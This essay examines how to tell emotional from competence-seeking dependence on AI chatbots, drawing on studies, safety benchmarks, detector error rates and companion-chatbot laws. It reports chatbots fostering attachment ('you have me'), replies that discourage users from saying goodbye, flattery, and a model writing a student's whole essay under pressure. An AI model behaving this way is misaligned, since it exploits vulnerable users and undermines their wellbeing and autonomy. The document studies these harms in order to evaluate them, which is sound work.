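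A user's view of a companion chatbot can change quickly. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants asked her companion whether she would still be single at college, it told her she would be fine and added "you have me". She said this changed it in her eyes from something like a tool to something like a person. More often, the change seems gradual. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes emotional reliance that deepens in stages, much as it does between people.

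The British trial suggests that practical conversation offers limited protection against attachment. Half the participants discussed politics with the AI, and sadness at parting rose over the month in every condition, including theirs. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access, so it may have been a reaction to the ending rather than a slow growth in attachment.

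Suppose Piotr is building a cycling app with a chatbot that congratulates him each time the app works. In January, a questionnaire classifies him as a competence-seeker. In April, his father falls ill. Piotr mentions it to the chatbot while waiting for code to run, and it asks about his father the next two nights. By July, he finishes coding early so that they can talk. An evaluator who still relied on the January label would say he uses the chatbot to improve his app.

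### Romance games and roleplay

Vasiliu contrasts chatbots with gaming disorder, which centres on achievement, competition and mastery rather than emotional connection. The contrast doesn't hold for every game. Leila, another invented player, spends her evenings courting a character in a romance game because he makes her feel cared for. She sends him gifts to raise his affection score, and a higher score unlocks the next date.

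Leila would agree that she plays for comfort, but so would most people who bought the game. She would also agree that she plays to advance, because advancing and being loved are the same thing in this game. A researcher could learn from her answers what kind of game she plays, but very little about what kind of player she is. The distinction already fails within gaming when a game sells a relationship. It seemed to work because researchers had mostly studied games such as World of Warcraft, where winning and escaping are easier to tell apart and any affection comes from other players.

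Leila's character in a scripted romance game says the same lines to everyone who reaches the same scene, and eventually the lines run out, while a companion chatbot can respond to what its user said last night and carry on indefinitely. If that makes a product better at creating attachment, a study that followed new users of both should find that emotional answers rise more over time among the chatbot users.

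In roleplay, an evaluator can't be sure whether the feelings expressed are the user's or the character's. When someone writes "I can't live without you" as an exiled queen, the feeling may be only the queen's. Nguyen and colleagues set aside 41 of their 155 transcripts because they consisted entirely of storytelling and might not reflect the user's own state. Excluding them was sensible, but it leaves out a form of heavy use that Shen and colleagues found more often than companionship in their Reddit cases.

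Roleplay can also become attachment. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who used ChatGPT to play out a romance with an idol. He created five virtual lovers based on the same person and spent about two hours a day with them, while his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced them with two sisterly characters and gave up love stories, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. His depression may have made him vulnerable, and one case over ten days can't show that changing the characters caused his improvement. But the case is a good reason to ask about the product before concluding that the problem lies in the person.

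### Why vulnerability still matters

A defender of the user label can accept all of this and still reply that some people are more likely than others to become dependent. The best evidence for that reply comes from *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents in the spring and again in the autumn of 2022. Distress predicted later dependence on AI, after allowing for how dependent the adolescents already were in spring. Dependence did not predict later distress, as it should have if products were making contented adolescents both dependent and miserable.

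Huang and colleagues also tested whether four reasons for using AI helped to explain the link between distress and dependence. Because they had only two surveys, they checked separately whether distress in spring predicted each reason in autumn and whether each reason in spring predicted dependence in autumn. The wish to escape and the wish for social contact passed both tests, but entertainment and practical use didn't. This fits the emotional account well, but it provides little evidence about competence-seekers. They tested only routes that start from distress, so their analysis would miss anyone who became dependent without being distressed.

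The study has a more serious limit as evidence about chatbots. ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, and the researchers counted voice assistants and social robots as AI. Few of these products could have held a user the way a current companion chatbot can. The researchers also didn't compare products, so their result concerns which adolescents were at greater risk, not what a product added to that risk. In the half-year between the surveys, the share of adolescents who counted as dependent rose from 17% to 24%, which stable differences between adolescents can't explain by themselves.

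More recent evidence also links distress to emotional use. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reviews a study of young adults in which those who used AI for emotional support were more depressed and anxious, while those who used it to learn were less so. Emotional use was associated with loneliness among the men but not the women. According to the review, very few studies have yet followed adolescents over time.

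The reply works as a defence of vulnerability but not of the markers. Huang and colleagues measured anxiety and depression directly rather than inferring them from someone's use of AI for comfort, an inference that fails with a companion chatbot. An evaluator who wants to know whether Nadia is vulnerable should ask about her mood and her life, preferably before she has used the product for long.

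Dependence may also come from the user and the product in combination. Dagnino and colleagues describe a study that linked ChatGPT's companionship features to emotional dependence and treated anxious attachment as a factor that alters the link. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial by Jiang and colleagues (2026), in which AI companions drew time and energy away from human relationships, but only in some groups.

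### Separating the user from the product

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would recruit 400 people who were new to chatbots and measure their loneliness, anxiety and depression before they started, so that the product could not affect the answers. Half of the sample would be vulnerable by these measures. The researchers would then randomly give half of each group a neutral assistant and the other half a companion-like version of it, and count how many people had become dependent after six months. With 100 people in each of the four combinations, they might get any of these results:

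| Possible result | Neutral, not vulnerable | Neutral, vulnerable | Companion-like, not vulnerable | Companion-like, vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user matters | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Only the product matters | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Each adds to the risk | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| The combination matters | 10 | 12 | 12 | 40 |

If dependence is determined only by the user, the label is justified. Vulnerable people would then be three times as likely to become dependent whichever product they got, and making the product less companion-like would help nobody.

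If only the product affects who becomes dependent, the label "emotionally vulnerable" is useless, but an evaluator who assigned it afterwards might never notice. Suppose she applied it to all 80 people who had become dependent. Only 40 of them were vulnerable at the start, the same proportion as in the whole sample, while 60 had used the companion-like version, so she would mostly be labelling people by the product they had been given.

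If each adds to the risk, an evaluator can use the label to find people who need more help, and the company still has a reason to change the product for everyone. In the last result, vulnerability raises the number of dependent users by 2 on the neutral assistant and by 28 on the companion-like one. A researcher who tested only the neutral assistant would conclude that vulnerable users needed no special attention, which would be a serious mistake for the companion-like product.

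Statisticians call the difference between those two effects, 28 − 2 = 26, an interaction. In a design with four equal groups, the estimate of an interaction has twice the margin of error of the estimate of a product's average effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes about four times as many people. A sample of 400 would be enough to detect an interaction of 26, but realistic interactions are likely to be much smaller.

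The British trial found that a warmer product increased attachment when users were randomly assigned to it, so the user can't be the only factor. Huang and colleagues found that distress came before dependence, so the product probably isn't the only factor either. Neither study shows whether the two risks simply add up or whether companion-like products are especially risky for vulnerable people. The trial's researchers measured depression, anxiety and loneliness before it began, so an easy first test would be to compare the effect of warmth on participants with high and low scores.

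Researchers would struggle to justify giving lonely people a companion chatbot that discourages them from leaving for six months. They could instead work with people who already use one and remove a single feature for a random half of them, such as the replies that discourage goodbyes. If the vulnerable users in that half then spent less time with the companion and felt no worse, the feature had caused part of what looked like their need. The study would have to leave the companion's personality alone, because the Replika case suggests that changing it could itself cause distress.

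## What a wellbeing evaluation could do with the distinction

Following new users for six months would take too long for a company that releases several models a year. Before a release, companies and outside researchers usually test a model by sending it messages and scoring its replies. They can learn from this whether a chatbot encourages a lonely user to see friends, but not how many users are lonely or why they keep coming back.

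### What current evaluations score

OpenAI has made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests for new models. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) separates healthy engagement from concerning use, such as an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT that damages someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In the test, a language model judges whether ChatGPT's replies in difficult conversations break the company's policy on unhealthy dependence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of replies that passed rose from 50.7% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 97.6% for the October version. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so neither figure describes everyday conversations. Even clinicians who rated replies about emotional reliance and other mental health topics agreed with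 one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI sets different limits on emotional reliance for different users, but it sorts them by age rather than by motive. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on that model's safety tests, describes stricter limits for anyone the company knows or predicts to be under 18. OpenAI trained the model not to take part in romantic roleplay with these users or offer itself as a substitute for real relationships. The model did better than its predecessor on a test of these standards.

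Anthropic's standard tests of harmful requests, user wellbeing and bias also concern the model's behaviour. They assess how the model handles requests that touch on these areas, as Anthropic explains in its card for another model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 performed about as well on them as Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages. A third were real messages to ChatGPT, and the rest were real messages that language models had rewritten. The paper checked the replies against nine requirements. For example, a chatbot should not claim to have feelings, flatter the user, offer to replace human relationships or prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for. Grok 4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, while the DeepSeek and Qwen models failed about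 60%. The requirements are defaults that an informed adult may override, for instance by asking for roleplay, so a violation shows how a model treats someone it knows nothing about.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, score emotional and cognitive forms of dependence separately. They combined 26 sets of tests, including one on emotional dependence and one on cognitive offloading, which means handing one's thinking to a machine. For each behaviour, a language model wrote three scenarios and adapted each for a teenager and an adult. Another model then played the user for up to six turns with the chatbot, and a third judged whether the behaviour had occurred. The ten chatbots they tested had these average pass rates:

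| Set of tests | Showed the desirable behaviour | Avoided the undesirable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | 62.8% | 35.0% |
| Cognitive offloading | 51.9% | 22.9% |

In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. When the student pressed, the model wrote the whole essay and called the draft "ready to paste in".

These rates don't show how often chatbots behave this way in ordinary use, because the simulated users tried to provoke failures. The comparison between ages also rests on few conversations. The chatbots were 27 percentage points less likely to suggest small steps to try alone when the user was a teenager than when the user was an adult. With three scenarios and ten chatbots, that is a difference of 8 conversations out of 30. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues stress that passing a test doesn't show that users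 become less dependent.

The two sets of tests roughly match relational and instrumental dependence, but neither identifies a competence-seeking user, who might still need a different reply. A student loses something when a chatbot writes her essay, while a shopkeeper who only wants a working stock list may lose nothing when it writes the program. An evaluator who scored both replies by the same rule would misjudge one of them.

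### Evidence from real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They were looking for disempowerment, by which they mean that an AI leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own or act against their values. A language model rated each relevant conversation from none to severe for this risk and for four conditions that might increase it. Three of these conditions also matter for dependence:

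| Condition | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | A pleasant bond, with the person's self-worth intact | "I don't know who I am without you" |
| Reliance | Habitual checking, or discomfort without the AI | Unable to function without the AI |
| Vulnerability | Some stress, but good coping | An acute crisis or an immediate danger |

About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, and fewer than one in 1,000 carried a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs. Conversations rated higher for attachment, reliance or vulnerability generally carried a higher risk of disempowerment. Such ratings can therefore be informative without dividing users into types, and one conversation can score high on both attachment and reliance.

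The ratings are fairly rough. Over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and "moderate" is within one level of "severe". Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, partly to protect privacy, so they couldn't see whether anyone's use was growing. They also didn't rate the wish to feel capable.

An evaluator who relied on these studies would probably miss Ines, the programmer who runs four coding agents in the evenings and sleeps five hours a night. Sharma and colleagues first removed conversations with little relevance to disempowerment, such as purely technical ones. Huang, Zhu and colleagues kept only casual conversation in English. Both choices suit the harms these studies examined. In Sharma and colleagues' data, under 1% of software conversations carried at least a moderate risk of disempowerment, compared with about 8% of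 those about relationships and lifestyle. But these figures cover risks to users' beliefs, values and actions, and don't measure lost sleep like Ines's.

### Writing simulated users

The safest way to use the distinction is to write simulated users, because that avoids the risk of mislabeling real people. Suppose two simulated users, Nadia and Piotr, each write at one in the morning, "I can't sleep, can we keep going?" Nadia has been describing her day to the chatbot, while Piotr has been using it to repair his app. If the chatbot gently suggests rest to Nadia but offers Piotr another feature to build, the evaluator has found a weakness that a test with one generic user would have missed.

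ImpactBench offers a way to keep such comparisons fair. Its scenarios fix some of the simulated user's moves, such as mentioning a deadline in the third message, and the simulated user improvises in between. Repeated conversations differed 6% of the time in whether they covered the scenario's aims, compared with 19% without the fixed moves. An evaluator could give Nadia and Piotr the same moves and change only their reasons for using the chatbot.

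The simulated users also have to behave like real ones. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' internal experts rated 81% of the sampled conversations as somewhat or very realistic. However, the simulated users had instructions to persist and change tactics when a chatbot deflected them, which means much of their insistence came from those instructions rather than from any motive.

Stereotyped test users would be a bigger problem. If every emotional user is tearful and every competence-seeker is a cheerful programmer, the evaluator learns only whether the chatbot notices obvious distress. The set should include someone like Owen, who seeks reassurance through his coursework, and someone like Samir, who wants both relief and a feeling of competence. It should also include people who use a chatbot heavily and are doing well.

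The evaluation would also need more conversations. With 30 conversations for each kind of user and a pass rate near 50%, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 10 points, an evaluator would need about 400 conversations for each kind of user.

### Reporting results by subgroup

An average can hide harm to a minority. Suppose a company gives 1,000 volunteers a new version of its assistant and counts how many say that they can't control their use. Before the trial, it asked them how much they use chatbots to relieve distress. The figures are invented:

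| Motive to relieve distress | People | Lost control with the old version | Lost control with the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| Weaker | 900 | 45 | 27 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 65 | 57 |

A company testing a new version of its chatbot could find that it looks better overall, even though it is worse for users with a strong motive to relieve distress. Reporting that subgroup's results separately would reveal this. The company would need to ask about motives before the trial and choose its subgroups in advance, because if it checks twenty subgroups afterwards, at least one will probably look worse off just by chance.

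Mislabelling makes real differences look smaller. If 40 of the 100 people in the first group were there by mistake and reacted like everyone else, the proportion who lost control would rise from 14% to about 19%, instead of from 20% to 30%. The company might then dismiss the change as noise, but the mislabelling would not cause anyone to receive the wrong treatment.

A company could report competence-seeking in the same way, but it would need to ask a separate question, such as how strongly people want to find out what they can do.

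### Responding to a particular person

Changing how a chatbot treats one person is much riskier, because the company has to be right about that person. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment. Platformer calculated in 2025 that this was about 1.2 million people, based on more than 800 million weekly users.

Imagine a detector that finds 90% of these people (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million weekly users, it would give these results:

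| | Shows signs of attachment | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The detector would flag 11,335 people, 1,350 of them (12%) correctly. Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when almost everyone is unaffected. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its task with testing for a rare disease. The detector would need a specificity of about 99.86% for half of its flags to be correct.

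The first classifier would still not have identified anyone's motive. If a second classifier sorted the 11,335 flagged people into emotional and competence-seeking users and was right 80% of the time, only 1,080 of them, fewer than one in ten, would both have signs of attachment and receive the correct label. Most competence-seekers without emotional attachment would not reach the second classifier.

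These error rates are illustrative, since OpenAI published none with its estimate. The hypothetical detector would flag over seven times as many people as OpenAI counted, so OpenAI's method must produce fewer false alarms or correct for them. The estimate covers possible signs of attachment in one week's conversations, which is different from dependence.

More of the detector's flags would be correct where more users have the problem. If 5% of users were affected, the lower of Sun and colleagues' two estimates for their high-risk group, 83% of its flags would be correct. A companion app might have a rate that high, but affectionate messages are normal there and would be harder to interpret. If specificity fell to 90% as a result, only 32% of the flags would be correct.

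Waiting for a second flag could help. If the detector's mistakes were unrelated from week to week, 92% of the people it flagged two weeks in a row would have signs of attachment. But many mistakes would repeat. For example, a novelist flagged for drafting love letters with ChatGPT one week will probably draft more the next week and be flagged again.

OpenAI's treatment of teenagers shows that a company can already change a model's behaviour based on something it has inferred about a user. A document can confirm a user's age, but Nadia may not know whether she talks to a chatbot out of loneliness or habit, so she would have no simple way to disprove a wrong label.

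### What a wrong label costs

A company that looks only for emotional attachment could overlook a competence-seeking user who is coming to harm. Ines, for example, never tells her agents she loves them. If the company's dashboard lists her as a productive professional, nobody will ask why she keeps breaking her promise to stop at eleven. The same could happen if the company correctly labels her a competence-seeker but her manager believes such users are safe.

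The opposite mistake is to treat a contented companion user as ill. Marek, another invented user, is 70 and talks to a companion chatbot for an hour every evening. He sleeps well and sees his daughter twice a week. One night the chatbot stops using his nickname and recommends a therapist, because a classifier has flagged him as emotionally vulnerable. He loses something he enjoyed and learns that the company thinks he is unwell. He may move to a service with fewer safeguards. Sahandi and Banks found that the people who felt closest to their AI were the least lonely, so users like Marek may not be rare.

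How accurate a label needs to be depends on what the company does with it. The imaginary detector flags about seven people wrongly for each one it flags correctly. Acting on its flags is worthwhile only if the benefit to that one person outweighs the combined burden on the other seven. A friendly question about whether to stop for the night might be worthwhile, since it takes a few seconds of Marek's time, but removing his companion's personality almost certainly wouldn't be.

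Some help doesn't require sorting users by type of dependence. OpenAI has added break reminders that depend on how long a session has lasted. A chatbot could also let users choose a stopping time and then keep to it. That would suit Nadia and Ines equally well, and Marek could ignore it.

### The privacy cost

To find 1,500 people in a million, a company has to analyse the conversations of all one million. With the imaginary detector, it would then hold records suggesting that more than 11,000 people were emotionally vulnerable, and most of those records would be wrong. Someone could steal the records, or a court could demand them. The company could also misuse them to keep people talking who find it hard to end a conversation.

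Inferring a motive is more intrusive than spotting a worrying message. One sentence may be enough to show that someone is in danger, but an evaluator would need weeks of Nadia's conversations to judge why she keeps returning. If she knew they were being reviewed, she might stop mentioning her loneliness, and the chatbot would have fewer chances to encourage her to meet people.

Sharma and colleagues limited the intrusion by having software analyse the conversations and summarise them by group, and they read raw messages only with the user's permission. This method can measure how common a pattern is, but it can't identify a person who needs help. OpenAI is working on safety summaries that help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, but has so far limited them to self-harm and harm to others. That limit is sensible because a threat to someone's life can justify more intrusion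 than a guess about why they stay up late.

### Legal duties to detect dependence

Laws on companion chatbots differ on whether providers must look for dependence. As enacted, neither California's law nor New York's requires providers to detect it or to distinguish between kinds of it. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, to remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires providers to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

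China's internet regulator proposed a broader duty in draft rules published for comment in December 2025. Providers of chatbots that imitate people and interact with users emotionally would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. The regulator may have changed this wording when finalising the rules. The draft covered Nadia's companion and probably not Piotr's coding tool, so its scope had a similar effect to dividing users by motive. Such a duty would also give providers a legal reason to build the sort of detector that is wrong about most of the people it flags.

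### Alternatives to sorting users

An evaluator could replace the two labels with continuous scores. The LLM-D12 already scores relational and instrumental dependence separately, and a few more questions could cover relief from distress and the wish to feel capable. Volunteers would answer for themselves, so evaluators wouldn't have to guess their motives from their messages. But a high score doesn't by itself show harm. Farida, who has a brain injury and relies on a chatbot to organise her day, would score high on instrumental dependence for good reasons.

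Measuring harm and control over time would deal with that problem. Each month, an evaluator could ask volunteers about their sleep, contact with other people, missed obligations and any failed attempts to cut down. Ines and Owen would stand out, but Farida and Marek would not, and the evaluator wouldn't need to know anyone's motive. This approach is close to how the WHO defines gaming disorder.

Neither hours of use nor satisfaction would be a good substitute. The New York Times reports that the heaviest users in the OpenAI and MIT trial fared worst on average, but Farida is a heavy user too. Satisfaction can even mislead. In a separate set of conversations rated by users, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with at least a moderate risk of disempowerment received higher approval than average.

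The monthly questions would need a comparison group, because a new baby might be the reason Ines is sleeping badly. A company could randomly give volunteers different versions of its assistant and compare how they fared. It would also have to keep contacting people who stopped using the product, since some will have left because they recovered and others because it was making them miserable.

An evaluator could also test different users with different product features to find which combinations are risky. The full version is the experiment with neutral and companion-like assistants, but simulated users allow a cheaper one. An evaluator could simulate four users (lonely, competence-seeking, both and neither) and run each with four versions of a product (plain, warm, with memory, and with replies that discourage goodbyes). At 400 conversations for each of the 16 combinations, this would take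 6,400 conversations, far fewer than the 48,540 in ImpactBench. It would show whether a warm version discourages lonely users from leaving more than it does other users, but not whether real people become dependent.

Such a test would also cover the features of the finished product, which most model evaluations leave out. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested models without the memory, interface and other features of finished products, any of which could change the results. Huang, Zhu and colleagues' wider design code includes avoiding excessive notifications and supporting users' own time limits, which an evaluator can't check by reading a single reply.

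If a company could use only one of these alternatives, it should measure harm and control over time, because that would find people in trouble whatever their reasons for using a chatbot. It could ask about motives afterwards. Once Ines has said that she can't stop, someone can ask her what keeps her working, and she can correct them if they misunderstand.
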